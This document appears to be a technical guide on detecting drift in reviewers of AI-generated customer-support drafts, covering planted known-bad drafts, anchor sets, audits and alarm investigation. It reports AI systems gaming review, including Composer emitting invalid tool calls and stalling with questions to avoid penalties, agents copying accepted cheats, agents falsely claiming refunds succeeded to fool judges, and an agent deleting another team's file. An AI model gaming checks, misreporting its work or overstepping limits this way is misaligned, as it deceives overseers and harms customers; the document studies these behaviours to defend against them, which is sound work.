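*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) largely reconciles the two findings. The researchers reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and, in one condition, told participants after each answer whether it was right. As blue dots became rarer, participants with feedback became less likely to call a dot of a given colour blue, while those without it became more likely to. Their threshold for calling a dot blue changed, but their ability to tell the colours apart hardly did. The likely explanation is that people with feedback notice their false alarms and become cautious, while people without it notice only that they are saying "yes" less often, and compensate.

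Most reviewers of AI drafts seldom learn whether a decision was right, so they may behave like the group without feedback. Suppose an update halves the defect rate to 2%. The rejection rate should fall to 3.4%. But if reviewers respond to the cleaner drafts by becoming fussier, and f rises from 1.875% to 3.5%, the rejection rate stays at 5% and doesn't show the improvement. It could also fail to show deterioration. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less willing to call a dot blue, and a reviewer who sees more bad drafts may start to tolerate the milder ones. The share of targets changed much more in these experiments than the share of bad drafts usually would for a support team, so the effect on real reviews could be smaller.

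Standards also shift because people form some of their criteria only while grading a model's outputs, as Shankar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Who Validates the Validators?*. A reviewer who decides in the third week that replies shouldn't apologise twice will reject drafts they would have accepted in the first week. The team can reduce this shift by having reviewers grade a few hundred drafts and agree on written guidelines before the baseline period.

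When the reviewer is a model, any version change can make it harsher or more lenient. Sunkavalli tested five upgrades of essay graders, and severity changed in all five. *AI Code Review Drift*, a practitioner's article on tianpan.co, lists other parts that can change: the prompt, its worked examples, the documents the reviewer retrieves and the test set the team uses to validate the reviewer. Different people may edit these parts, and a series of small, reasonable edits can add up to a different standard.

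### Putting known-bad drafts in the queue

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to give reviewers drafts that the team already knows are bad:

1. Collect drafts whose faults an independent audit has confirmed, or plant realistic faults in good drafts.
2. Match the mix of faults to what recent audits have found, including the subtle ones.
3. Add about 50 a week to the ordinary queue at random times, with nothing to distinguish them from other drafts.
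4. Block them from reaching customers, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Record the decisions separately and leave them out of the rejection rate.

A reviewer with an 80% catch rate should reject about 40 of the 50. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 5.7 percentage points, or about 3 outputs, so a week with 37 or 43 rejections is little evidence of a change. If the team treats 31 or fewer as a signal, a reviewer who hasn't changed will trigger a false alarm about once in 400 weeks.

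| True catch rate | Chance of a signal each week |
|---|---|
| 80% (stable) | 0.25% |
| 70% | 14% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 40% | over 99% |

The collapse to 40% would therefore appear in the first week, while a fall to 70% would take about seven weeks on average to appear. A CUSUM of misses would detect the smaller fall sooner.

The average catch rate can hide a change in which faults a reviewer catches. tianpan.co gives the example of a code reviewer that catches 80% of bugs overall, but 95% of one kind and 40% of another. An update could reverse the two figures without changing the average. The team would need about a month of known-bad drafts to measure the catch rate for each of four kinds of fault with a standard error of 5.7 points.

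Airports already use this method in their Threat Image Projection systems, which insert fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners immediately when they have found one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a screener whose monthly score drops below the standard has to take remedial training.

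Testing reviewers with known-bad cases also changes how they perform. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, where only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding known targets helped students find more of the real ones, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two different targets, this mainly helped people find whichever one appeared more often among the known cases. If a support team plants only wrong refund amounts, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but not other faults. The measured catch rate would then overstate how often they catch the others.

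*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found less welcome side effects from adding known cases, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic experiment, people found more real targets than under the usual double reading but also raised more false alarms, and they were about equally good at telling targets from non-targets. Adding fifty known-bad drafts a week would raise the share of bad drafts that the support team's reviewers see from 4% to only 5.7%, so any such effect should be much smaller. The team should still start adding them before the baseline period and keep the number constant, because otherwise the check itself could change the rejection rate.

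Planted faults may also be easier to catch than the generator's own. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the generator's own faults by its miss rate on faults from an independent source. If reviewers miss 20% of the planted faults but 50% of the generator's, as measured by audits, the ratio is 2.5, and the planted faults make the reviewers look much better than they are. This is most concerning when the reviewer is a model related to the generator, because the two may share blind spots. Ghanem cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and recommends measuring the ratio again whenever either model changes.

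### Second reviews

The team can't use known-bad drafts to measure the false rejection rate. They could plant good drafts as well, but a reviewer who wrongly rejects 1.875% of them would make about one mistake in 50, so measuring the rate would take thousands of drafts.

Checking the rejected drafts again takes far fewer reviews than planting good drafts to reach the same precision. In a normal week, reviewers reject 140 of 2,800 drafts, and about 50 of those are good. If a careful second reviewer identifies these 50, the team can divide them by the week's roughly 2,690 good drafts to estimate f, the share of good drafts that reviewers reject. This gives 1.9%, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. Planting 140 good drafts would take the same number of reviews but give a standard error of 1.1 points. The second reviewer shouldn't know that a colleague has rejected the drafts, so the team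 should mix them with some accepted ones.

*Blind double review* can also measure the catch rate without planted faults. Two people judge the same random sample of drafts without seeing each other's decisions, and a third determines which of the rejected drafts are really bad. Chen and Howe describe a similar arrangement at Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements.

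Suppose two equally good reviewers both read 1,000 drafts. In the baseline period, 40 drafts are bad and the first reviewer catches 32 of them. The second catches 80% of those 32, or about 26. After the failure described at the start of this section, 80 drafts are bad and the first reviewer again catches 32, but the second catches about 13 of those 32. The number of confirmed catches is unchanged, but the overlap has dropped from 80% to 40%, which shows that the catch rate has also dropped to 40%.

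This calculation assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, and they usually aren't. Suppose half of the bad drafts have obvious faults that each reviewer catches 70% of the time, and the other half have subtle faults that each reviewer catches 10% of the time. The true catch rate is 40%, but the second reviewer will catch 62.5% of what the first caught, because most of those drafts have obvious faults. Double review therefore tends to overstate the catch rate. It can also fail to reveal a change that affects both reviewers equally, such as a habit the whole team has picked up.

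Reviewers should record their decision before they see any recommendation from a model. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine's answer if they first had to form their own. A second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's verdict before deciding is not independent either.

Ghanem also proposes comparing the *override rate*, which is how often people reject what the machine produces, with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a system known to make mistakes isn't reviewing it. The support team would plot its rejection rate next to the defect rate from an independent audit. After the failure, the rejection rate would barely move, from 5% to 4.9%, while the defect rate would rise from 4% to 8%. If the rejection rate is well below the defect rate, reviewers are missing bad drafts.

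A match between the two rates doesn't show that the reviewers are good. If 4% of drafts are bad, someone who rejects 4% of drafts at random will produce a match. The rates are equal whenever the number of bad drafts that pass equals the number of good drafts that are rejected, so the team still needs to know the catch rate. Ghanem's article is an analysis with no experiments, but its suggestion requires nothing extra from a team that already runs audits.

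### Anchor sets

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of drafts with trusted labels that the reviewer judges again at intervals. The generator has already written these drafts, so later changes to it can't affect them. If the verdicts change, the reviewer must have changed.

The method suits model reviewers best, since people remember drafts they have seen before. Suppose the set has 100 bad drafts and 100 good ones, and the automated reviewer rejects 80 of the bad ones before an update and 70 after it. Because the drafts are the same both times, the team can count how many verdicts changed. Suppose 12 bad drafts went from rejected to accepted and 2 went the other way. If the update had made the reviewer neither harsher nor more lenient, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. If the team had used a different sample of 100 bad drafts each time, a gap of 10 or more rejections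 would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

A model can give different verdicts on the same draft even when nobody has changed the model. The team should have the model judge the whole set several times during the baseline period to learn how many verdicts normally change. Each run should use the same settings and queue as ordinary drafts, because a check that runs through a separate system could miss a change in the live one.

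Labels also go out of date. If the company changes its refund policy, a reviewer that follows the new policy will disagree with the old labels and appear to have drifted. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. The reviewer should judge the old and new sets in the same week, so that the team can tell the effect of the new labels from a change in the reviewer.

### Deciding whether the reviewer or the generator changed

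Li ran the most detailed test of anchor sets, combining one with a monitor of the generator. A cheap model scores every output, and an expensive model, the trusted reviewer, scores a random sample. An e-process raises an alarm if quality falls in any topic. After every fifth output, the reviewer also scores one anchor, drawn at random from 200 that people had labelled. A second e-process tracks the gap between the reviewer's scores and the human labels, and raises an alarm if the reviewer has become harsher or more lenient.

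A harsher reviewer can trigger both alarms, because it gives lower scores to new outputs too. Li therefore uses a waiting period, called a *guard window*, to decide what to blame:

- If neither alarm sounds, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm sounds before the quality alarm, or within the guard window after it, the reviewer has changed.
- If the quality alarm sounds and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm, the generator has changed.

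Li tested the rule on two public datasets, using assistants' answers from HelpSteer2 and summaries from TL;DR. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 outputs with a change after the first 300. In some runs, a smaller Gemini model replaced the original reviewer, which raised most average scores slightly, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In others, the original reviewer got a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. The table shows how often the rule gave the intended answer.

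| What changed | Intended answer | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Reviewer's model | Reviewer | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Reviewer's prompt, in half the runs with a worse generator too | Reviewer | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Generator only | Generator | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The results for the new model show that anchors can detect a small change, but these results are a weak test of the rule. The new reviewer was more lenient and the monitor detects only declines in quality, so the change could hardly have made the generator look worse. Detection was also slow, taking about 500 outputs in a typical run.

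The stricter prompt is a better test because it did lower quality scores. The figures in the table use a guard window of 300 outputs. With a window of 50, the rule wrongly identified the generator as the cause in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs, compared with 10 at 300. A longer window delays the decision about the generator, but it did not change how many real declines the monitor found.

In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the generator had also got worse. Li counts "reviewer" as the correct answer for those too, because nobody can trust a quality alarm from a reviewer that has changed. That is sensible, but a team that stopped at that answer would miss the generator's decline. After repairing or recalibrating the reviewer, the team should use it to score the recent outputs again.

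Checking too few anchors can make the rule identify the wrong cause. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 outputs, a large artificial drop in the reviewer's scores set off the quality alarm long before the anchor alarm. The rule then wrongly attributed the drop to the generator in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs in which only the reviewer had changed. A team that reviews more outputs to detect drift faster therefore also has to check anchors more often.

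Simpler methods did worse on the same anchor scores. The repeated z-test gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. A Page–Hinkley test with a properly set threshold kept false alarms low but detected the new reviewer model in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

The main setup costs about 64% as much as having the expensive reviewer score every output, and the anchors account for 20 of those percentage points. The runs with the stricter prompt and the long guard window cost 68% to 71% on HelpSteer2. A version that costs 21% misses most declines in the generator.

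Li built all the streams by drawing from stored scores, with the same length and time of change, so the figures don't show how the method would do on live traffic. The reviewers also gave scores on several criteria. A reviewer that only accepts or rejects provides less information per anchor, so a support team using one would probably need more than 200 anchors to detect an equally small change. The anchor alarm pools all topics, which makes it slow to detect a reviewer that has changed only on, say, technical questions.

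An anchor set shows whether the reviewer has changed, but the catch rate also depends on the drafts. If the generator's mistakes become harder to spot, an unchanged reviewer will catch fewer of them, while its verdicts on the old anchors stay the same. Mistakes can become harder to spot by chance after an update, or because the team has trained the generator on the reviewer's decisions. To detect this, the team has to audit recent drafts that the reviewer accepted. In the example at the start of this section, a careful check of 200 accepted drafts would find about 10 bad ones instead of the usual 2.

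## When the generator learns to pass the reviewer

Suppose the support team's rejection rate falls from 5% to 3.4% and stays there. The generator may have halved its defect rate from 4% to 2%, with reviewers still catching 80% of bad drafts. Or the defect rate may still be 4%, but the faults have become harder to see and reviewers catch only 40% of them. The log looks the same in both cases, but the number of bad drafts that pass review each day falls from 3.2 to 1.6 in the first and rises to 9.6 in the second.

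Selecting outputs because they pass review tends to make the remaining faults harder to detect. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, whenever the team trains the generator on the reviewer's decisions, people adjust the prompt until rejections fall, or the system retries until the reviewer accepts an output.

### Training on review decisions

A log of accepted and rejected drafts is convenient training data. A common approach is to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what reviewers prefer, and then adjust the generator to get higher scores from it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether that is getting fewer refund amounts wrong or stating wrong amounts in a way that reviewers seldom question.

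Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this pressure increases. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in large numbers, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised a language model's outputs for the proxy score, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

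The fall also occurred without any training of the language model, under a method called *best-of-n*. The model writes n outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed the formula

**R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)**

The distance d measures how far the selected outputs are from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if the score peaked when selecting the best of 10 outputs, selecting the best of about 740 would erase the gain.

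Proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. These were GPT-3 models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

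A generator can also learn to pass human reviewers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong.

AI agents can also pick up tricks from each other's work without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see a shared record of teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". If a generator looks up past drafts as examples, its team should therefore block its access to rejected ones rather than rely on the label to discourage copying.

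### Tuning the prompt

A team that tries several prompts and keeps the one with the fewest rejections is also selecting for outputs that pass review. Part of the apparent gain is luck. If the team tests five equally good prompts on 400 drafts each, and the true rejection rate is 5%, the lowest of the five observed rates will average about 3.8%. That gain disappears once the prompt is in use, and a second test on new requests would show that it was luck.

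A gain that comes from the reviewer's weaknesses survives a second test. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which AI agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of these failures, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that did not exist in the database. Five language models acting as judges were poor at telling these false claims from real successes, with a best AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing language.

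In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of judges and simpler detectors in roughly 20–25% of cases. An instruction to end every reply by confirming that the problem is solved could therefore lower the rejection rate without solving any more problems. Whoever added the instruction might reasonably believe that customers prefer a clear ending.

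### Retrying until something is accepted

Retries can lower the final rejection rate even if the model, the prompt and the reviewer stay the same. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests. It can solve 900 of them, and 90% of its drafts for those are good. It can never solve the other 100, perhaps because the company's documents don't contain the answer. The reviewer accepts every good draft and rejects 80% of the bad ones. After each rejection the system tries again, up to a limit.

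With one attempt per request, the system writes 810 good drafts and 190 bad ones. The reviewer rejects 152 of the bad drafts and accepts 38. The table shows what happens with more attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Requests still rejected | Good drafts accepted | Bad drafts accepted | Bad share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 810 | 38 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 70 | 875 | 55 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 52 | 880 | 68 | 7.2% |
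| 5 | 33 | 880 | 87 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 11 | 880 | 109 | 11.0% |

Going from one attempt to ten cuts final rejections from 15% to 1%, but it raises the share of accepted drafts that are bad from 4.5% to 11%. Retrying gets 70 more customers a good reply, but 65 of those replies come from the second attempt and nearly all the rest from the third. Later attempts mostly give bad drafts for unsolvable requests more chances to get past the reviewer. Each bad draft has a 20% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 89%.

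*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for retrying until acceptance. If each attempt passes with probability *a*, and is wrong but passes with probability *b*, then the draft that eventually passes is wrong with probability *b/a*. That probability is 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%, for solvable requests and 100% for unsolvable ones, regardless of the number of attempts. Retrying raises the bad share because drafts for unsolvable requests grow from 2.4% to 9% of accepted drafts.

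Drafts accepted on later attempts are therefore more likely to be bad. In the example, 4.5% of the drafts accepted on the first attempt are bad, compared with 21% on the second, 71% on the third and 96% on the fourth. A team could stop after two rejected attempts and pass the request to a person.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in real models. They had language models write short programs, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the reviewer, and checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of hidden tests. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The models solved easy tasks within a few tries, and on the remaining hard tasks a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

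Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when wrong programs do harm. If one wrong program cancels out the benefit of four correct ones, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even without counting the compute each attempt uses. In the support example, the same penalty makes one attempt slightly better than two. The size of the effect varied widely between models, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify, and they tested only programming. But the ceiling on accuracy applies to any reviewer that sometimes accepts bad work. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a few attempts give nearly the same success rate as they would with a perfect reviewer, while with many attempts the ceiling limits the success rate. In the example, the ceiling is 88% of requests, compared with 90% for a perfect reviewer.

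A chart of first attempts would stay at 15% throughout, provided the log contains the real first attempts. If the generator's own software checks its drafts and retries before submitting one, the first draft in the log has already passed that check. The team should log those internal attempts too.

Retries also contaminate training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives that accepted outputs are more likely to be wrong when the task is harder for the model. If a reviewer passes all good drafts and 20% of bad ones, 2% of accepted drafts are bad when 90% of attempts are good, and 64% are bad when only 10% of attempts are good. A generator trained on accepted drafts would therefore learn most of its mistakes from the requests it already finds hardest.

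### What happened at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. It collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result. It can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison run on live users, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, so training on review decisions can bring real but modest improvements.

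Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, which the model has to issue in a valid format to read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This was harder to classify as a fault than the first behaviour, because a question is sometimes the right response. But part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the editing rate fell steeply. The engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

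In both cases, difficult work disappeared from the set of examples that counted. Hard requests can disappear from a rejection rate in the same way. Suppose a tenth of the support team's requests are hard, and reviewers reject 23% of the drafts for these and 3% of the others, for an overall rate of 5%. The generator then starts to respond to every hard request with a question. If the log doesn't count questions as drafts, the rejection rate falls to 3%. If it counts them and reviewers accept them all, the rate falls to 2.7%. Either way, 40 of the 400 customers in the daily sample are still waiting for an answer.

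The team should therefore count sampled requests as well as drafts, and chart the share of requests that end in each outcome: an answer, a question, a refusal, a technical failure or no decision. In the example, questions would jump from almost none to 10% of requests, and a p-chart would show the jump on the first day.

*CARE* gives no quality label to timeouts and missing files. This rule works only if the generator can't cause them. If it can, and the team trains it on the labels, failures can collect in the unlabelled category. The team can leave these cases out of the rejection rate, but it should chart how often they occur.

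Sometimes a smaller denominator is the goal. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, trained Cursor's autocomplete model with a reward for accepted suggestions, a penalty for rejected ones and zero for showing nothing. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and usage was the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). In that case, users got about the same help with fewer interruptions. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the model can complete more code correctly.

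Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated score. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users object when their work doesn't get done, so every attempted cheat works like a bug report. This argument is good for faults that users notice quickly, but weaker for a subtle bug that stays in the code for months, because the user's initial response looks like approval. Both of Composer's tricks also arose with real users, because the rewards recorded only part of what those users wanted.

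### How much automated checks can miss

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured the gap between an automated check and a more demanding human review. In a study published in March 2026, it asked four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 AI-written code changes. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which automated tests decide whether a change resolves a real software issue. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change.

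On average, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the automated score. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. Some rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code and some didn't solve the problem.

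A large gap alone doesn't show that a generator has learned to pass the check. The automated tests never measured style, so the gap could have been there from the start. Growth in the gap would be better evidence, but METR's evidence of growth is weak. The gap grew by about 10 points a year across the five models, with a standard error of 5.5. Among the models that were the best available when released, it grew by 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, and the newest is more than a year old.

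Recent tests of deliberate shortcuts show large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

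With so few scenarios, small differences mean little. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Nobody has shown that the rates apply to customer-support replies. But the differences between models are large enough that a team should expect switching models to change how often drafts pass review without doing the job, and should check after every switch.

### An audit that the generator never learns from

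The best defence is a weekly independent audit by someone other than the usual reviewers, with access to the full documents and the customer's account. The team plots the audited defect rate next to the rejection rate, as it does when checking its reviewers, and watches the difference:

**gap = audited defect rate − rejection rate**

| | Rejection rate | Audited defect rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
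| Baseline | 5% | 4% | −1.0 points |
| Drafts really improve | 3.4% | 2% | −1.4 points |
| Faults become harder to see | 3.4% | 4% | +0.6 points |

The baseline gap is negative because reviewers wrongly reject more drafts than they wrongly accept. The direction in which the gap moves matters more than its level. The warning sign is a rise in the gap, which occurs when the rejection rate falls but the audited defect rate doesn't.

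The audit needs a fairly large sample. With 200 audited drafts a week, the baseline gap over four weeks has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the team sets the limit to give a false alarm about once in 400 four-week periods, the chart has only about a 50% chance per period of detecting the change in the last row.

Counting only the bad drafts that reviewers accepted is more sensitive than using the gap, which also includes chance variation in false rejections. The audit would normally find about 6 such drafts in 800, and about 19 after the change. If 15 or more trigger the alarm, the false-alarm rate is similar and the chance of detection is about 86%. The gap is easy to understand, so it makes sense to show it to managers but base the alarm on the count.

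A wider gap can also mean that the reviewers have become tired or careless, which the known-bad drafts in their queue would reveal.

The audit stays independent only if nobody uses its results to train the generator, choose a prompt or decide which drafts to send. If the team tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the best audit result, the audit has become another reviewer that the generator is selected to pass. Similarly, Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The team can still fix the faults that auditors find by collecting new examples of the same faults from other drafts and leaving the audited drafts out of the training data.

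The support team could check accepted replies without relying on anyone's reading of the draft by recording how many customers reopen their ticket within a week. If customers reopen 10% of tickets after a good reply and 50% after a bad one, the overall rate rises only from 10.3% to 11.0% when the faults become harder to see. That is just over two standard errors for four weeks of reviewed tickets. Reopened tickets are therefore a weaker signal than the audit, but they take almost no effort to collect. The team should keep them out of training too, since a generator rewarded for fewer reopened tickets could learn to discourage customers from writing back.

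### When the auditor has the same blind spot

The gap chart fails if the auditor misses the same faults as the reviewer. Suppose the generator replaces half of its visible mistakes with mistakes that neither the reviewer nor the auditor can see. The true defect rate is still 4%, but the rejection rate falls to 3.4%, the audited defect rate falls to 2% and the gap is −1.4 points, just as if the drafts had improved. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI agents for research in economic theory, warns of the same problem when the proposing model and the checking model both accept a flawed step.

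Using another company's model as the auditor may not help. The five judges in Advani's tests came from four companies, and all did poorly. Neither explicit checklists nor the full task specification solved the problem, though the judges were older models and current ones may do better. Human auditors can also share a blind spot with reviewers, particularly if they had the same training and guidelines.

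Checks that don't rely on reading the reply are more promising. If a draft promises a refund, a program can look for the refund in the payment records. In one of the three settings in Advani's data, the simulated customer could check independently whether the agent had done what it said. False claims of success made up 3% of failures there, compared with 45–48% in the other two. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one setting with only 15 false claims, and other differences between the settings could explain it.

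Another option is to plant opportunities to cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both people and language models can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and builds shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. A support team could send requests from test accounts on which refunds are blocked. Any draft saying that the refund has gone through is then false, and a simple script can count these drafts. The method detects only cheating that uses the planted shortcuts.

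Some faults would escape all of these checks. For example, a draft might contain plausible but wrong advice about a warranty. If the company's own documents contain the same mistake and the customer never makes a claim, reviewers and auditors will find nothing wrong, and payment records will show no problem.

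## Investigating an alarm and deciding what to do

An alarm is evidence that the rejection rate has changed, but several causes can produce the same rise or fall. The support team can look for the cause in this order:

1. Check the recording, using the raw counts of reviewed, rejected and undecided drafts.
2. List every change to the model, prompt, tools, documents and policies since shortly before the rise began.
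3. Look at the reviewer controls, such as anchor sets and known-bad drafts.
4. Break the rejection rate down by request type.
5. Run a fixed set of requests through the current generator and the previous one, and compare the drafts.

The first four checks mostly use data the team already has, while the last needs hundreds of new reviews. To keep the average investigation short, the team should start with the check most likely to find the cause per hour of work. Suppose recording faults cause 15% of alarms and take half an hour to check for, while generator decline causes 40% but takes 20 hours of reviewing to confirm. Checking for recording faults then has a 30% chance of success per hour, compared with 2% for generator decline. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* likewise recommends trying the obvious explanations first and choosing tests that support some explanations while ruling out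 others.

There seem to be no published figures on what causes rejections of AI drafts to rise, but records from other systems suggest that ordinary technical faults are common. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood examined outages of one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines and found that most were not mainly about machine learning. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied serious incidents at Microsoft and attributed 27.2% to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customer misuse and 12.7% to operator error. But poor answers were the main symptom in only 10.7% of these incidents, so the proportions may differ for a slow rise in rejections.

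### The recording and the timeline

A rate can rise because its numerator has grown or its denominator has shrunk, so the team should plot the two separately. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, did this for an English hospital trust whose ratio of actual to expected deaths had jumped from 99 to 118 in a year. Actual deaths were stable, but expected deaths had fallen, especially at one of the trust's two hospitals. Staff there had been recording fewer secondary diagnoses per patient, which made the patients look healthier than they were. Patients' average stay had been getting longer, which doesn't suggest that they were less ill. Mohammed and Stevens couldn't say how much of the rise came from the recording, but the trust's own review of case notes found no significant concerns about care. They also describe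 a model used in Queensland, in which investigators check the data first and examine the quality of care only if the evidence justifies it.

A recording fault can also look like a change in the inputs. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. Monitoring detected a gradual fall in troponin blood tests. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code that was missing from the model's training data, and linking it to the old code solved the problem. Faust and colleagues advise fixing such faults before considering retraining.

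The day the CUSUM was last at zero gives a rough starting date for the rise. A change just before that date is a good lead but not proof, because a team that changes something every week will nearly always have made a change close to the start of a rise.

Several changes can also overlap, so finding one cause doesn't rule out another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why users of its coding assistant saw quality decline in spring 2026. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16 it added a prompt instruction to write less. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

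### Rerunning a fixed set of requests

The rerun compares two versions of the generator on the same requests, with the same reviewers:

1. Take several hundred requests from the baseline period, with the documents and account data as they were then.
2. Generate a draft for each with the current version and with the last version from before the rise.
3. Mix the drafts, hide which version wrote them and have the usual reviewers judge them all in the same week.
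4. Count the requests for which reviewers reject only one of the two drafts.

A change in the input mix or base rate can't affect the comparison, because both versions get the same requests. A stricter reviewer rejects more drafts from both versions. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the team can use drafts it saved from that model during the baseline period.

The breakdown by type can let the team rerun far fewer requests. Suppose it shows that only the rejection rate for technical questions has changed, rising from 10% to about 15% and lifting the overall rate from 5% to 7%. The team reruns 300 technical questions. Reviewers reject both versions' drafts for 22 of them, only the previous version's draft for 8 and only the current version's for 24. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 24 would occur about 0.7% of the time. To get equally strong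 evidence from requests of all types, the team would need to rerun about 1,000, which means 2,000 reviews instead of 600.

If the current version does worse, the team can restore the old model, prompt and tools one at a time to find the part responsible. Anthropic removed lines from its prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the new instruction.

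A rerun that finds no difference is weaker evidence, because it covers only the requests in the set. Anthropic's evaluations, for example, did not reproduce the problems at first, and a set of requests that each start a new session could never have triggered the bug in idle sessions. The team should therefore also run both versions on a sample of requests from the week of the alarm, and replay whole conversations where it can.

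### Patterns to look for

The table shows what the team would typically see if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Total rejection rate | Rates within types | Anchor results | Fixed-request rerun | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator decline | Usually up | Up in at least one type | Same | Current version worse | Higher defect rate, within types too |
| Input-mix shift | Up or down | Same | Same | No difference | Defect rate moves with the mix but is the same within types |
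| Base-rate shift | Up or down | Up or down | Same | No difference | Error rates the same within each true class |
| Stricter reviewer | Up | Up | More rejections | No difference | Same defect rate |
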